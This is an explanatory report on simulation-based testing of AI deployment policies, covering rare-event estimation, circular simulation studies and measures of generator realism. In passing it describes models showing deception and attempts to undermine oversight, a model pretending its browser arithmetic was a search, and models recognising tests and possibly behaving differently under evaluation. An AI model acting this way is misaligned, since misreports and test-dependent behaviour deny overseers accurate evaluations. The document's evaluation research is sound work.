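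weight = (probability of the world under the generator) / (probability of the world under Q)

violation probability ≈ (sum of the weights of the rollouts that break the limit) / n

Suppose the hospital's drug database fails on one night in 1,000, and a harmful order gets through on a fifth of those nights and on no others. In 1,000 plain simulated nights, the hospital should expect one database failure and would probably see no harmful orders. If it instead made the database fail on half of the nights, about 500 nights would have a failure and about 100 would have a harmful order. Each of those 100 nights has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one night in 5,000, which is the rate the generator implies. Without the weights, the hospital would report a harmful order on 10% of nights, which is 500 times too high.

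The estimate is right on average only if Q can produce every kind of failure the generator can. A badly chosen Q can also make the estimate less precise, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), a review of simulation testing for systems such as cars and aircraft. A few very large weights are a warning sign, because a handful of rollouts then determine the estimate. Mixing in some draws from the original distribution keeps the weights from growing without limit.

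Importance sampling works best when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of input. Kim and colleagues found that 82% of one model's failures on a juggling problem came when a particular fraction was 2/7. They had a program learn which inputs caused failures and sample those more often. This cut the number of runs by a factor of 156 in the best case, but the reduction was usually far smaller, and some problems showed none. In a similar test with harmful requests, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimates as 10,000 plain ones.

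Other methods don't need a separate Q. Multilevel splitting treats a very rare event as a chain of less rare ones. If one run in 100 reaches a warning stage, and one in 100 of those goes on to fail, the overall chance is one in 10,000. The tester can waste fewer runs by copying those that reach the warning stage and continuing the copies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to text. As a model writes, the method moves the remaining samples towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

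These methods can fail without any obvious sign. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several of them on small models whose true probabilities were known from about four billion random inputs. For the rarest events, the importance sampling methods often found no input that triggered the event, so they estimated its probability as zero. Another method tended to overestimate the probabilities.

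Those results count against one of MAP-AI's rules. Where a tester can't calculate the weights, Duffey treats the unweighted result as a conservative upper bound, but this is correct only if Q makes failures more common. Suppose the hospital is wrong about the cause, and harmful orders happen only on ordinary nights, when two drugs with similar names get confused. Making the database fail on half of the nights would then halve the number of ordinary nights, so the unweighted result would be half the probability of a harmful order under the generator.

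Importance sampling also can't correct errors in the generator. The weight of 0.002 is based on the assumption that the database fails on one night in 1,000. If it actually fails on one night in 100, harmful orders are ten times as common as the hospital estimated.

### Finding failures and counting them

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any case in which the system fails, finding the most likely such case, and estimating how often the system fails. The first task requires no probabilities. A search program can try thousands of strange orders and keep adjusting them until one gets past the pharmacist.

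Anthropic's *Petri*, a tool for this kind of search, uses AI agents to probe another model in many invented situations. Anthropic ran it on 14 leading models, starting from 111 written instructions, and drew out behaviour that included deception and attempts to undermine oversight. This is good evidence that the models could behave that way in those situations. But the share of tests that ended badly would depend on which situations the researchers chose and how hard the agents pushed, so it wouldn't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

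Duffey encourages such searches but keeps their results separate from the risk estimates. Every reported figure has to come from a distribution of worlds that the tester has declared, either the generator's own or a stress distribution such as "nights when the database is down". A figure from a stress distribution applies only to the worlds in that distribution. In the example above, a harmful order gets through on 20% of nights with a database failure, and the hospital can report that number as long as it also states the condition.

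Estimating how often a failure would happen takes information that the search for failures doesn't provide. Suppose a search finds that the agent confuses two drugs when the doctor has a heavy cold. The hospital can add colds to its generator, but it also has to find out how often doctors dictate with a cold. It may not need that number before acting. If a confirmation prompt for those two drugs adds almost no work, it is worth adding whether the confusion would happen once a week or once a decade.

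A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how thoroughly a search has covered the possible disturbances, but these measures include only disturbances that the simulation can represent. If the hospital's generator can't produce colds, even an exhaustive search won't find a failure that depends on them.

### When is an estimate a bound?

MAP-AI requires testers to report the generator's assumptions, how they calibrated it, and how the results change with its main settings. Reporting these does not make a weakly calibrated result a bound, as the hospital's 59% and 9% showed. The bold policy's 7.8% is not a bound either, because it is too low if the real chance of entering the adverse state is above 2% a step and too high if it is below.

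*Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation* (2015) shows how to bound a simulation's results. The analyst starts from a set of possible input distributions, such as every distribution with a given range and mean, and searches it for the ones that give the highest and lowest results. The interval between those results contains the true value if the given range and mean are correct. Random rollouts from one distribution in the set don't provide this bound, because they don't search for the extremes.

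The hospital could get an upper bound on its violation probability in the same way. Under full review, the chance that a harmful order reaches a patient rises with the agent's error rate and falls as pharmacists catch more errors. If the hospital has evidence that the agent errs at most once in 1,000 orders and that pharmacists catch at least nine errors in ten, it only has to check the highest error rate together with the lowest catch rate. If errors are also independent, this gives an upper bound of 59%. If the hospital can't justify assuming independence, the bound rises to 90%, because the chance that at least one harmful order reaches a patient can't exceed the expected number that do, which is 9,000 × 1/10,000, or 0.9.

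Both figures count only the agent's own errors. A pharmacist with 300 orders to read might also change a correct order to a wrong one, and changing the error rate or the catch rate would not account for that harm. To bound all harmful orders, the hospital would have to add such mistakes to the generator and find a defensible upper limit for them too.

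## What have simulated policy tests found, and how much was assumed?

When the people who design a deployment policy also write the generator that tests it, a good score may come from the policy or from what they assumed about it. Three studies from 2026 describe their inputs in enough detail to show, at least in part, which of the two produced their results.

### Three invented hospitals

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM), a policy for health systems that run many AI agents at once. Under UALM, every agent has a named owner in a central register and can access only the patient data it needs. A central system settles conflicts between agents, blocks forbidden actions and revokes an agent's credentials when the agent is retired. No health system had data from running UALM, so the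 authors simulated it.

The simulation used three invented organisations: a 150-bed community hospital that starts with 4 agents, a 400-bed regional system with 10 and an 800-bed academic centre with 22. Each ran under four regimes: no governance, the register alone, UALM, and "NIST RMF-Lite", which applies general risk management principles from the US standards institute NIST. The main test had 1,000 six-month rollouts for each pairing of organisation and regime, or 12,000 in total.

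Seven kinds of event can occur in any month. The base probabilities per agent are:

- 8% for drifting from approved behaviour;
- 6% for seeing more patient data than the agent should;
- 5% for losing its owner;
- 4% for duplicating another agent;
- 4% for a prompt injection, which is an attempt to hijack the agent with planted text;
- 3% for a conflict with another agent;
- 2% for the vendor ending support.

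The authors adjust some of the probabilities for agents that have more access to patient data or do more critical work. None of them comes from data, because nobody had collected any on fleets like these.

In month six, the regional system had 0.12 incidents per agent under UALM and 0.24 under NIST RMF-Lite. The paper reports this as a 56% improvement, but these figures give 50%, or at most about 53% allowing for rounding. Revoking an agent's credentials took 3.1 days under UALM and 15.5 days under NIST RMF-Lite.

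The difference in incidents goes back to an input. The authors assumed that UALM detects 78 to 92% of events, depending on the type, and that NIST RMF-Lite detects 25 to 50%. They also assumed that UALM takes time to reach full strength. It works at 50% of full strength in the first month, then at 65%, 78%, 87%, 93% and 97%, which averages 78%. Multiplying the assumed detection rates by that average gives:

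lowest rate: 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 61%

highest rate: 0.92 × 0.78 ≈ 72%

The authors report "observed" detection rates of 62 to 74%, slightly above the first calculation. The rates are higher because the number of agents grows, so more events happen in the later months, when UALM is closer to full strength. Weighting each month by the regional system's expected number of agents gives about 64 to 75%. The published range lies between the two calculations, so the rollouts mostly returned numbers that the authors had put in.

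This test is circular. The register alone detected only 4% of conflicts between agents because the authors wrote the generator on the assumption that a register would detect very few. The test is still a reasonable check that the code does what they intended, but they present it as confirmation that UALM's several layers catch problems that a register alone can't.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, states this relationship openly, as a proposition. Suppose a monitor catches a violation with probability sᵢ in environment i, and environment i comes up with probability wᵢ. If the monitor gets one independent look at each violation, then

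detection rate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

If a monitor has sensitivity s at each look, its chance of catching a violation that persists for k looks is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, so a monitor that catches 60% of violations in one look catches 84% in two. The simulated rate follows from the assumed sensitivities, however many looks there are, so it isn't a measurement of a real monitor.

Statistical tests don't help with this problem. All 105 of Prakash and colleagues' comparisons had p-values below 0.001, but a p-value only helps to rule out sampling noise, and the authors had built in the difference. They put more weight on effect sizes, the largest of which was 6.06, for the time taken to revoke credentials. For that measure, the gap between the two regimes was about six times the typical spread between rollouts, but the generator determines both the gap and the spread.

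The authors also wrote a four-level scale of governance maturity. To reach the second level, an organisation must meet seven thresholds at once, such as limiting patient data to the minimum in at least 60% of workflows. UALM reached that level in 18 to 21% of rollouts and the other regimes never did. The authors take this as evidence that the scale can be used to distinguish good governance from bad. But in the regional system, NIST RMF-Lite limited patient data to the minimum in only 40.5% of workflows on average, and the authors had chosen both its powers and the 60% threshold.

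### What the sensitivity analyses varied

Prakash and colleagues ran two sensitivity analyses, but neither varied the assumed detection rates. In one, they multiplied the event probabilities by 0.5 or 1.5 and the growth in agents by 0.5 or 2. UALM still cut incidents by 56 to 63% compared with no governance, a result they call robust. But if each regime stops a fixed share of events, halving the number of events halves the incidents under every regime, so the percentage difference stays the same. For the same reason, the agent's error rate did not affect the hospital's choice between its two approval rules.

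The other analysis changed how quickly UALM reaches full strength, which does affect how many events it detects. If adoption stalls at 74% of full strength, UALM detects 58 to 68% of events in month six, whereas NIST RMF-Lite would detect at most 50% even at full strength. So UALM had the better detection rate in month six in every version of the test, apart from simulated outages of its central system.

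This second analysis did produce a useful result, although it too depends on the assumptions:

| Adoption of UALM | Assumed strength in month six | Incidents per agent in month six |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 99% | 0.106 |
| Default | 97% | 0.111 |
| Stalled | 74% | 0.186 |
| Slow | 72% | 0.198 |

In this generator, a health system gains much more from finishing the roll-out than from speeding it up. The authors say that stalling erases about 80% of the benefits, but their figures suggest a smaller loss for incidents. If an incident rate of 0.111 is a 60% reduction, the rate without governance is about 0.28, so a stalled programme still achieves a little over half of the full reduction.

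Two of the authors' proposed measures, the share of agents without an owner and the share that had drifted, did not reliably give a month's warning of incidents. The correlations were about 0.6 in the regional system and 0.4 in the community hospital, but about −0.5 in the academic centre, where high readings tended to come before fewer incidents. The authors suggest that incidents level off in a large fleet while the two measures keep rising. A real hospital has good reason to test these measures before relying on them, since they were unreliable even in a generator written by the people who proposed them.

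Prakash and colleagues are open about most of these limits. They describe their results as "model-based projections rather than observed performance" and call for pilots in real hospitals to calibrate the event rates and the pace of adoption. They also recommend testing several outage rates for UALM's central system, from 0.1% to 2% a month, but give results only for 0.5%. Even so, they conclude that the simulation demonstrates significant improvements over the alternatives. The simulation supports the weaker claim that UALM leads to about half as many incidents if it detects about twice as large a share of problems as general risk management does. A health system deciding whether to adopt UALM would still need to know whether it detects that large a share.

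### Six ways to delegate to an AI

Circularity can also enter through the score. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, asks how far an organisation should follow an AI's recommendations when it also has a trusted process of its own. The tests involve investment decisions, in which the organisation acts on a blend of the two:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

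The policy chooses α, the weight on the AI, at each step. Dixon compares six policies:

- static delegation, which doesn't adapt to the evidence;
- a confidence threshold, which relies on how confident the AI reports being;
- reliability only, which relies on the AI's past performance;
- Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls decisions towards the reference process;
- a policy in the style of SR 11-7, the US bank regulators' guidance on managing the risks of models;
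- Dixon's own policy, which plans ahead using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for making a series of decisions when the true state of the world is hidden.

Dixon ran 100 simulations at each of four levels of AI quality and scored all six policies on the same "governance utility". Every policy was given the same simulated markets, AI outputs and estimates of the AI's reliability, so none could score higher by having better information.

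| AI quality | Best policy | Score | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian shrinkage | −0.0016 | POMDP | −0.0022 |
| Fragile | POMDP | 0.0482 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0389 |
| Improving | POMDP | 0.0557 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0077 |
| High | POMDP | 0.0472 | SR 11-7 style | −0.0042 |

Simple shrinkage performs best when the AI is always poor, because the best response is to return quickly to the reference process. The POMDP policy performs best at the other three levels, and Dixon concludes that it is the strongest general-purpose policy.

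However, the POMDP policy chooses α by maximising something very close to the common score. Its objective is the expected return minus penalties for risk, for relying on the AI when the evidence is weak, for departing from the reference process and for intervening. The common score similarly rewards value gained from the AI and subtracts penalties for relying on it when model risk is high, for switching and for intervening. The other five policies follow rules that aren't designed to maximise this score. When the AI was good, all five scored below zero. They may have delegated badly, or they may have incurred penalties that only the POMDP policy was designed to avoid.

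Dixon also ranked the six policies by Sharpe ratio, which measures investment return relative to its volatility. The POMDP policy and the confidence threshold tied on this measure, each with an average rank of 3.00. On the governance score, the POMDP policy's average rank was 1.25 and the confidence threshold's was 4.25. The POMDP policy comes first overall because the overall rank is the average of the Sharpe ratio and governance ranks.

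A separate set of 500 simulations per scenario gives annual growth rates, which are easier to interpret. The last column below is a rough estimate of annual growth with a fixed 30% weight on the AI. It adds 30% of the AI's growth to 70% of the reference process's growth and ignores compounding.

| AI quality | Reference alone | AI alone | POMDP policy | Fixed 30% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
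| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.0% |

In three of the four scenarios, growth under the POMDP policy was about the same as it would have been under a fixed blend with a 30% weight. In the fourth, where the AI was fragile, adapting did better than the blend but not clearly better than ignoring the AI altogether. The 95% interval for the policy's growth there was 5.0 to 6.3%, which includes the reference process's 5.3%. The policy could still be useful to an organisation that doesn't know in advance which kind of AI it has. The comparison also favours the blend, because its 30% weight was chosen to fit these results.

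### Tests that could hardly fail

Dixon lists ten tests of the POMDP policy's behaviour and marks all ten "supported". Some of these results follow from how the policy is defined. In one test, Dixon changed only the AI's reported confidence, and the policy's reliance on the AI didn't change. Dixon had already proved that it wouldn't, as long as the evidence and recommendations stay the same, because reported confidence doesn't appear in the objective.

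Another test concerns Belief-at-Risk (BaR), a measure that rises when the organisation's beliefs are uncertain, change quickly or point to bad outcomes. The objective subtracts

λ × α × BaR

where λ is the size of the penalty. A higher BaR or a higher λ makes a large α less attractive, so the policy relies less on the AI unless effects on later decisions outweigh the penalty. The simulations found this pattern. That is useful verification of the code, but it isn't evidence that relying less on the AI in those circumstances leads to better decisions.

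In other tests, it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure. For example, Dixon marks "trust recovery" with an improving AI as supported, even though the policy's growth in that test was 0.39 percentage points lower than the reference process's.

Dixon also ran the POMDP policy on historical market data with stored AI outputs, some of which he degraded on purpose. As intended, the average weight on the AI rose from 0.17 in the low-reliability version to 0.54 in the high-reliability version. The policy had a higher Sharpe ratio than the AI alone when reliability was low (0.99 against 0.83), but a much lower one when reliability was high (0.39 against 1.56).

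In a further test on the same kind of data, Dixon improved the AI's evidence step by step, from a degraded version back to the original. As intended, the policy's weight on the AI rose, from 0.26 to 0.76, but its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon says the test isn't meant to find the best investment strategy. He also notes that these changes in quality don't directly measure forecasting skill, so the "better" evidence may not have predicted the market any better. The historical tests don't include the five rival policies, so the ranking of the six comes only from simulation.

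### Retrain, alert or roll back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) relied much more on real data, and most of its hypotheses failed. It examines what an operator should do when a deployed model gets worse because the patterns it learned have changed. The operator can retrain the model, alert a person while keeping the current model, or return to an earlier version.

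The policy, RAR, retrains the model only if a detector has flagged a change, enough correct answers have arrived to learn from, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. The new model then goes through a trial called a canary, in which it handles a fifth of the traffic and then, if it does well enough, all of it for a short period. If the new model does clearly worse than the old one, or the incoming data turn out to be corrupted, RAR restores the old model.

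The tests of RAR used 13 data streams. Eight are unaltered real data, including records of electricity, weather, airline flights and insect sensors, and the other five are real data with planted faults. Replaying records works well for this problem because the policy doesn't affect what happens next. For example, the choice of forecasting model doesn't change tomorrow's weather.

The score is the number of correct predictions minus the cost of the policy's actions:

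score = correct predictions − ρ × (retrains + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)

Here ρ is the number of prediction errors considered as bad as retraining once. The main test compared RAR with five simpler policies, running each policy 30 times on each stream, for a total of 2,340 runs. The authors wrote down six hypotheses beforehand.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| RAR beats the simpler policies on most combinations of stream and cost | Not supported. With ρ = 1, regular retraining or retraining at every detected change had the best or joint best score on all 13 streams |
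| Rollback limits the damage from corrupted data | Not supported. RAR rolled back but still scored below both retraining policies |
| Alerts prevent needless retraining without lowering the score | Partly supported. RAR retrained less before the planted faults on all five streams, but scored below detector-triggered retraining on four |
| The type of change determines which response is most common | Mostly not supported. Abrupt changes led to the least retraining, although the authors had predicted more |
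| The canary reduces the cost of bad retraining | Not tested as planned. Removing the canary, and rollback with it, raised the score on 11 of 13 streams |
| RAR recovers better than a policy with one fixed waiting period after every rollback | No difference on the planned stream |

RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat regular retraining, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing over a range of costs. On one of them, that range was about 41 to 1,013 errors per retraining. Before the test, the authors had chosen costs of 0.1 to 5 errors, a range they acknowledge was badly placed. They don't know whether real costs fall in the range that favours RAR.

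The rollback test also departed from the plan, which specified a stream with subtle corruption. The main test instead used obvious corruption, which a filter catches, leaving little for rollback to correct. The authors later ran the planned version and reported the change. After the corruption began, RAR rolled back a badly performing new model in 22 of 30 runs. It still scored 25,819 points less than detector-triggered retraining, a gap equal to nearly 5% of the stream's length.

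The test of recovery after a rollback shows how a generator can fail to produce the situation it was meant to test. The authors planted a spell of corrupted data shortly before a genuine change. They expected the policy with the fixed waiting period to still be waiting when the change arrived, while RAR would resume as soon as the data were clean. But neither policy was waiting when the change arrived in any of the 30 runs. An unrelated rollback, about 4,000 rows before the corruption, had triggered the fixed waiting period early, and it ended before the genuine change.

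Sadeghian and colleagues then built a new stream so that the corruption would trigger the first waiting period. This time the fixed policy got stuck in all 30 runs and RAR got stuck in none. RAR scored 2,027 points more. They call this an existence proof and don't treat the 2,027 points as an estimate of RAR's general advantage. If the genuine change had come 200 rows earlier, both policies would still have been waiting.

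The authors also predicted that RAR would do badly on streams where changes come faster than it can adapt. With their settings, RAR waits 800 rows for correct answers to arrive, collects 1,890 of them, and spends about 1,500 and 600 rows on the two stages of the canary, for a total of 4,790 rows. Three streams left enough time, and RAR beat detector-triggered retraining on two of them. Four didn't, and RAR lost on three of those and was about level on the other. Correcting the total to 6,390 rows doesn't change which streams left enough time. But when the authors switched to a different learning algorithm, one of the two wins became a loss. The prediction could have failed this test, though seven streams is a small sample.

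Sadeghian and colleagues also disclose that they didn't keep the original plan under version control, so readers have to rely on the authors' records to confirm that it was written in advance. Only some follow-up experiments have a time-stamped plan that predates the results. The failed hypotheses make the account somewhat more credible, since authors who invented hypotheses afterwards would probably have chosen ones that succeeded.

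Counting runs also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Twelve of the 13 streams come from five underlying datasets, and the 30 runs on each stream differ only in which traffic the new model receives during its trial. Counting rollouts is even more misleading for UALM, whose 12,000 rollouts contain no real operating data.

### Checks for a circular test

A simulation can favour a policy without anyone intending it. To show how easily this happens, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, invented a statistical prediction method that they didn't expect to be any better than existing ones. They registered a plan for a simulation study, ran it and found virtually no difference between their method and its closest established rival. Then they changed how the data were simulated until their method did well in some conditions, dropped the closest rival from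 the comparison, and reported only the favourable conditions, which made the method look like an improvement. Each step had a plausible excuse, and they stress that honest researchers can take such steps without noticing.

One safeguard is to give rival policies equal powers. Prakash and colleagues could rerun their test with NIST RMF-Lite detecting 78 to 92% of events, or swap the two regimes' detection rates. If the winner changes with the rates, then the rates mainly determine the result. Some differences in power may be real. For example, revoking credentials automatically is probably faster than doing it by hand. But estimating the size of such a difference requires evidence from outside the simulation.

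Competing policies also need to be scored and tuned fairly. Dixon could tune the other five policies on the common score, or judge all six on a measure that none of them optimises. Sadeghian and colleagues went further than most by comparing RAR with a strong alternative that accounts for the cost of retraining when deciding whether to retrain, which RAR does not. At the two lowest retraining costs tried in this comparison, the alternative beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams.

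Another safeguard is to let a critic write the generator. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, argue that researchers who propose a statistical method shouldn't also design the simulated data that test it. They want different groups to contribute generators to shared collections, possibly starting with an "adversarial collaboration" between people who disagree. At the hospital, a pharmacist who distrusts the high-risk list could write a generator in which many harmful errors involve unlisted drugs. A supporter of the list could write one in which pharmacists with 300 orders a day miss half the errors.

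If the list did better in both generators, the hospital would have a stronger case for it. If each author's preferred rule did better in that author's own generator, the hospital would at least know which facts to find out. But a critic's generator isn't necessarily more realistic, and Bartoš and colleagues accept that simulations alone can't establish how realistic a generator is.

Fixing the hypotheses first makes it harder to adjust a test until it gives the desired answer. The plan should cover the generator, the policies, the score and the results that would count as failure, and a time stamp lets others check when it was written. Pawel and colleagues point out, though, that simulations are easy to run, so someone can find a favourable set-up first and register it afterwards. They also suggest hiding the policies' names from the person analysing the results, or having one team generate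 the data and another analyse them. Changes to the plan are acceptable if the authors report them, as Sadeghian and colleagues did with their corruption test.

The simplest check is whether the result could have come out differently. Before running the simulation, the tester can try to calculate the result from the inputs, which takes two multiplications for UALM's detection rates. The tester can then look for plausible inputs that make the favoured policy lose. If there are none, the policy may be better for a reason that someone can state and check without a simulation, or the generator may leave out whatever would make the policy fail.

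The hospital's better option depends on what share of harmful errors pharmacists catch when they review everything. In the earlier example, the list does worse if they catch more than 72%. But if the staff assume that they catch 50%, the list will do better on average however many rollouts the staff run.

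## How is a generator's likeness to the real system measured?

The hospital can check its guess about how many errors its pharmacists catch only by comparing the generator with real data. Generator fidelity is how closely a generator's output matches the real system in the respects that matter for the decision. Researchers check it in several ways, which need different kinds of real data and miss different flaws.

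### Matching summary statistics

The simplest check is to calculate the same figures, such as the number of orders a day or the share of errors caught, from real and simulated records. A large mismatch shows that something is wrong, but a match is much weaker evidence that the generator resembles the real system.

Suppose pharmacists who review every order catch 90% of harmful errors on quiet days and 50% on busy ones, and half of the errors fall on each kind of day. A generator whose pharmacist always catches 70% matches the real average exactly. If 80% of harmful errors involve drugs on the high-risk list, this generator predicts that the list rule will catch 0.8 × 70%, or 56%, which is worse than reviewing everything. But every day is quiet under the list rule, so real pharmacists would catch 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is slightly better than reviewing everything. The generator's predictions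 rank the two rules wrongly even though it matches the records, because the records only cover reviewing everything.

A comparison is more informative when only the simulation differs between the two sides. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) simulated the release of a new model by having it write the next response in real conversations begun with an older one. As a check, the researchers also regenerated responses with GPT-5.4, the model that had written the real ones. Any difference beyond chance in how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved then had to come from the simulation. The rates were similar on records of OpenAI staff using a coding agent. On ChatGPT conversations, the researchers used the same comparison to trace most of their largest forecasting errors to the simulated environment.

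This check covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has decided to count. It also requires a model that is already in use, and the hospital doesn't have one.

### Reproducing a past episode

A tester can also check whether the generator reproduces a past event. Suppose two of the hospital's pharmacists were off sick for a week last winter, and the pharmacy recorded how long orders waited. The staff could enter the absences into the generator and compare the simulated waits with the recorded ones. This would test how the simulated pharmacists behave under strain, which comparing averages from an ordinary week doesn't do. But if the staff use that week to calibrate the generator, they need a different episode to test it. A match also wouldn't be evidence about the agent's errors, because the hospital had no agent last winter.

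After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaved as if it had run a search, a behaviour that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". They later simulated that release and found that their automated audit would have caught the behaviour beforehand. They consider this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. Reproducing a behaviour is also easier than reproducing its frequency. For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

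### Asking a judge to pick the real record

In a discriminator test, a judge, often a language model, sees a real record and a simulated one in random order and has to say which is real. The tester doesn't have to decide in advance which figures or episodes to compare, so the judge may notice flaws that the tester never thought to measure.

Williams and colleagues ran such a test on the coding agents that OpenAI's own staff use. One run can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file or querying a server, and the results depend on things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm that the simulation is meant to forecast. The researchers therefore had a second language model produce the tool results. They worked from about 120,000 recorded runs and gave this simulator up to four aids:

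- the original run, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other runs;
- read-only access to network services.

The judge, a version of GPT-5.4 with special instructions, saw the shared opening of a run and two versions of its final turn, one real and one simulated. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up.

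The judge may have been responding to more than the tool results. GPT-5.4 produced the real runs and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, so the runs could also differ in how the two models work. The researchers also revised the instructions of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, improving each against the other, so the 49.5% was measured against a judge that the simulator's instructions had been revised to fool.

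One of the aids also makes the test easier to pass. The simulator could consult the same real run that its output was compared with, so it could produce a realistic record by copying. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. A new deployment policy can also make the original run less useful, for instance when a pharmacist blocks an order that went through in the original record.

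### What a judge's score proves

Total variation distance measures how much two sources of records differ. It is the largest difference in probability that the two sources give to any event, where an event is any yes-or-no fact about a record:

distance between P and Q = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no record could come from both. For example, the hospital's two assumed error rates gave violation probabilities of 59% and 9%, so those two generators are at least 0.5 apart.

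This distance bounds the generator's error in the probability of any event, including breaking a limit. If a generator is within 0.02 of the real system under some policy, its violation probability for that policy is wrong by at most two percentage points. A tester therefore wants to show that the distance is small, but a discriminator test can only show that it is large.

To see why, let d be the distance. The two sources then overlap by 1 − d, so each record can be thought of as coming from the shared part with probability 1 − d, and from a part that only its own source produces with probability d. In a pair of independent records, both come from the shared part with probability (1 − d)². Either record could then equally well be the real one, and the best any judge can do is guess. Even if the judge gets every other pair right,

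share of correct picks ≤ 1 − (1 − d)² / 2

OpenAI's judge was right 88.4% of the time without the aids. That requires (1 − d)² to be at most 0.232, so d is at least about 0.52. Because the two versions in each pair shared an opening, this is a minimum for the average distance across openings. Some feature of the runs, possibly a complicated one, must therefore differ in probability by at least about 52 percentage points between real and simulated runs. The feature may have no bearing on safety. For example, a judge could be spotting an odd date format while the simulated tools fail as often as the real ones.

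With all the aids, the same formula gives a minimum distance of only 0.005. But it gives no maximum, because the judge may have missed differences that a better judge would notice. The judge's mistakes may also have offset its correct answers. If it always spotted invented network results but always mistook GPT-5.5's tidier code for the real system's, it could score 50% on pairs that were easy to tell apart.

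Even a perfect judge can score close to 50% when the generator leaves out something important. In an earlier example, the hospital's drug database failed on one night in 1,000, and a harmful order got through on a fifth of those nights and on no others. Suppose a generator reproduces every other night perfectly but never produces a database failure. A perfect judge recognises the real record whenever it contains a failure and has to guess the rest of the time, so it is right in

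0.001 + 0.999 / 2 = 50.05%

of pairs. The staff would need almost four million pairs to get a margin of error as small as that 0.05-point difference. Meanwhile the generator would put the chance of a harmful order at zero, when the true figure is one night in 5,000.

### When the tested model notices

If the hospital connects its real agent to simulated surroundings, the agent may recognize that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change how the agent behaves. For example, an agent that double-checked doses only when it suspected a test would make fewer dosing errors in the simulation than on the ward.

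Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise a test. They had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify complete records of GPT-5.2's work as tests or real use. The copies flagged between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. The copies relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the production conversations that they wrongly flagged, people were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

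Researchers also check whether a model remarks, unprompted, that it is being tested. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, it wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of records, compared with 0.018% in production. Because a model can suspect a test without writing so, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to recognise tests when asked as closer to an upper bound.

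OpenAI's simulated deployments came much closer to real use, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate on each of three measures of awareness. But these simulations begin with a real conversation and replace only the last response, so they contain little that a model could recognise as artificial. A hospital with no conversations to reuse would have to invent far more of the simulation.

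### Separating the task from its surroundings

A model might recognise a test from the task or from the task's surroundings, such as tool results that look invented. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, designed an experiment to separate these cues, reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). It took records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a language model summarise the task in each one, and reran those tasks in a simulator built on the testing tool Petri. The real and simulated records then contained the same kinds of task, so a judge had to rely mainly on the surroundings to identify the simulated ones.

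Most of the judge models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Unless that result is due to sampling error, even 62% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.13 under the formula above.

The institute also used the simulator for scenarios in which a model helps with safety research at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage it. All the judges found these scenarios more test-like than real use, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes, a cue that more convincing tool results wouldn't remove.

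Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be representative when its tasks make the model suspicious, as long as the same tasks come up in deployment, because the model will be suspicious there too. This would apply to some of the hospital's orders. An agent that becomes wary when it sees a tenfold dose in a test should also become wary when a real doctor dictates one. But if half of the test orders are tenfold doses, their frequency gives the agent a cue that it would never get on a real shift.

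Real records can look like tests too. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a judge pairs in which both records were real. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to label chats with harmful requests as tests and ordinary coding sessions as real use. A simulated harmful request may therefore be judged less realistic than a real coding session even if the generator is excellent. A fairer comparison would pair the simulated request with a real harmful one.

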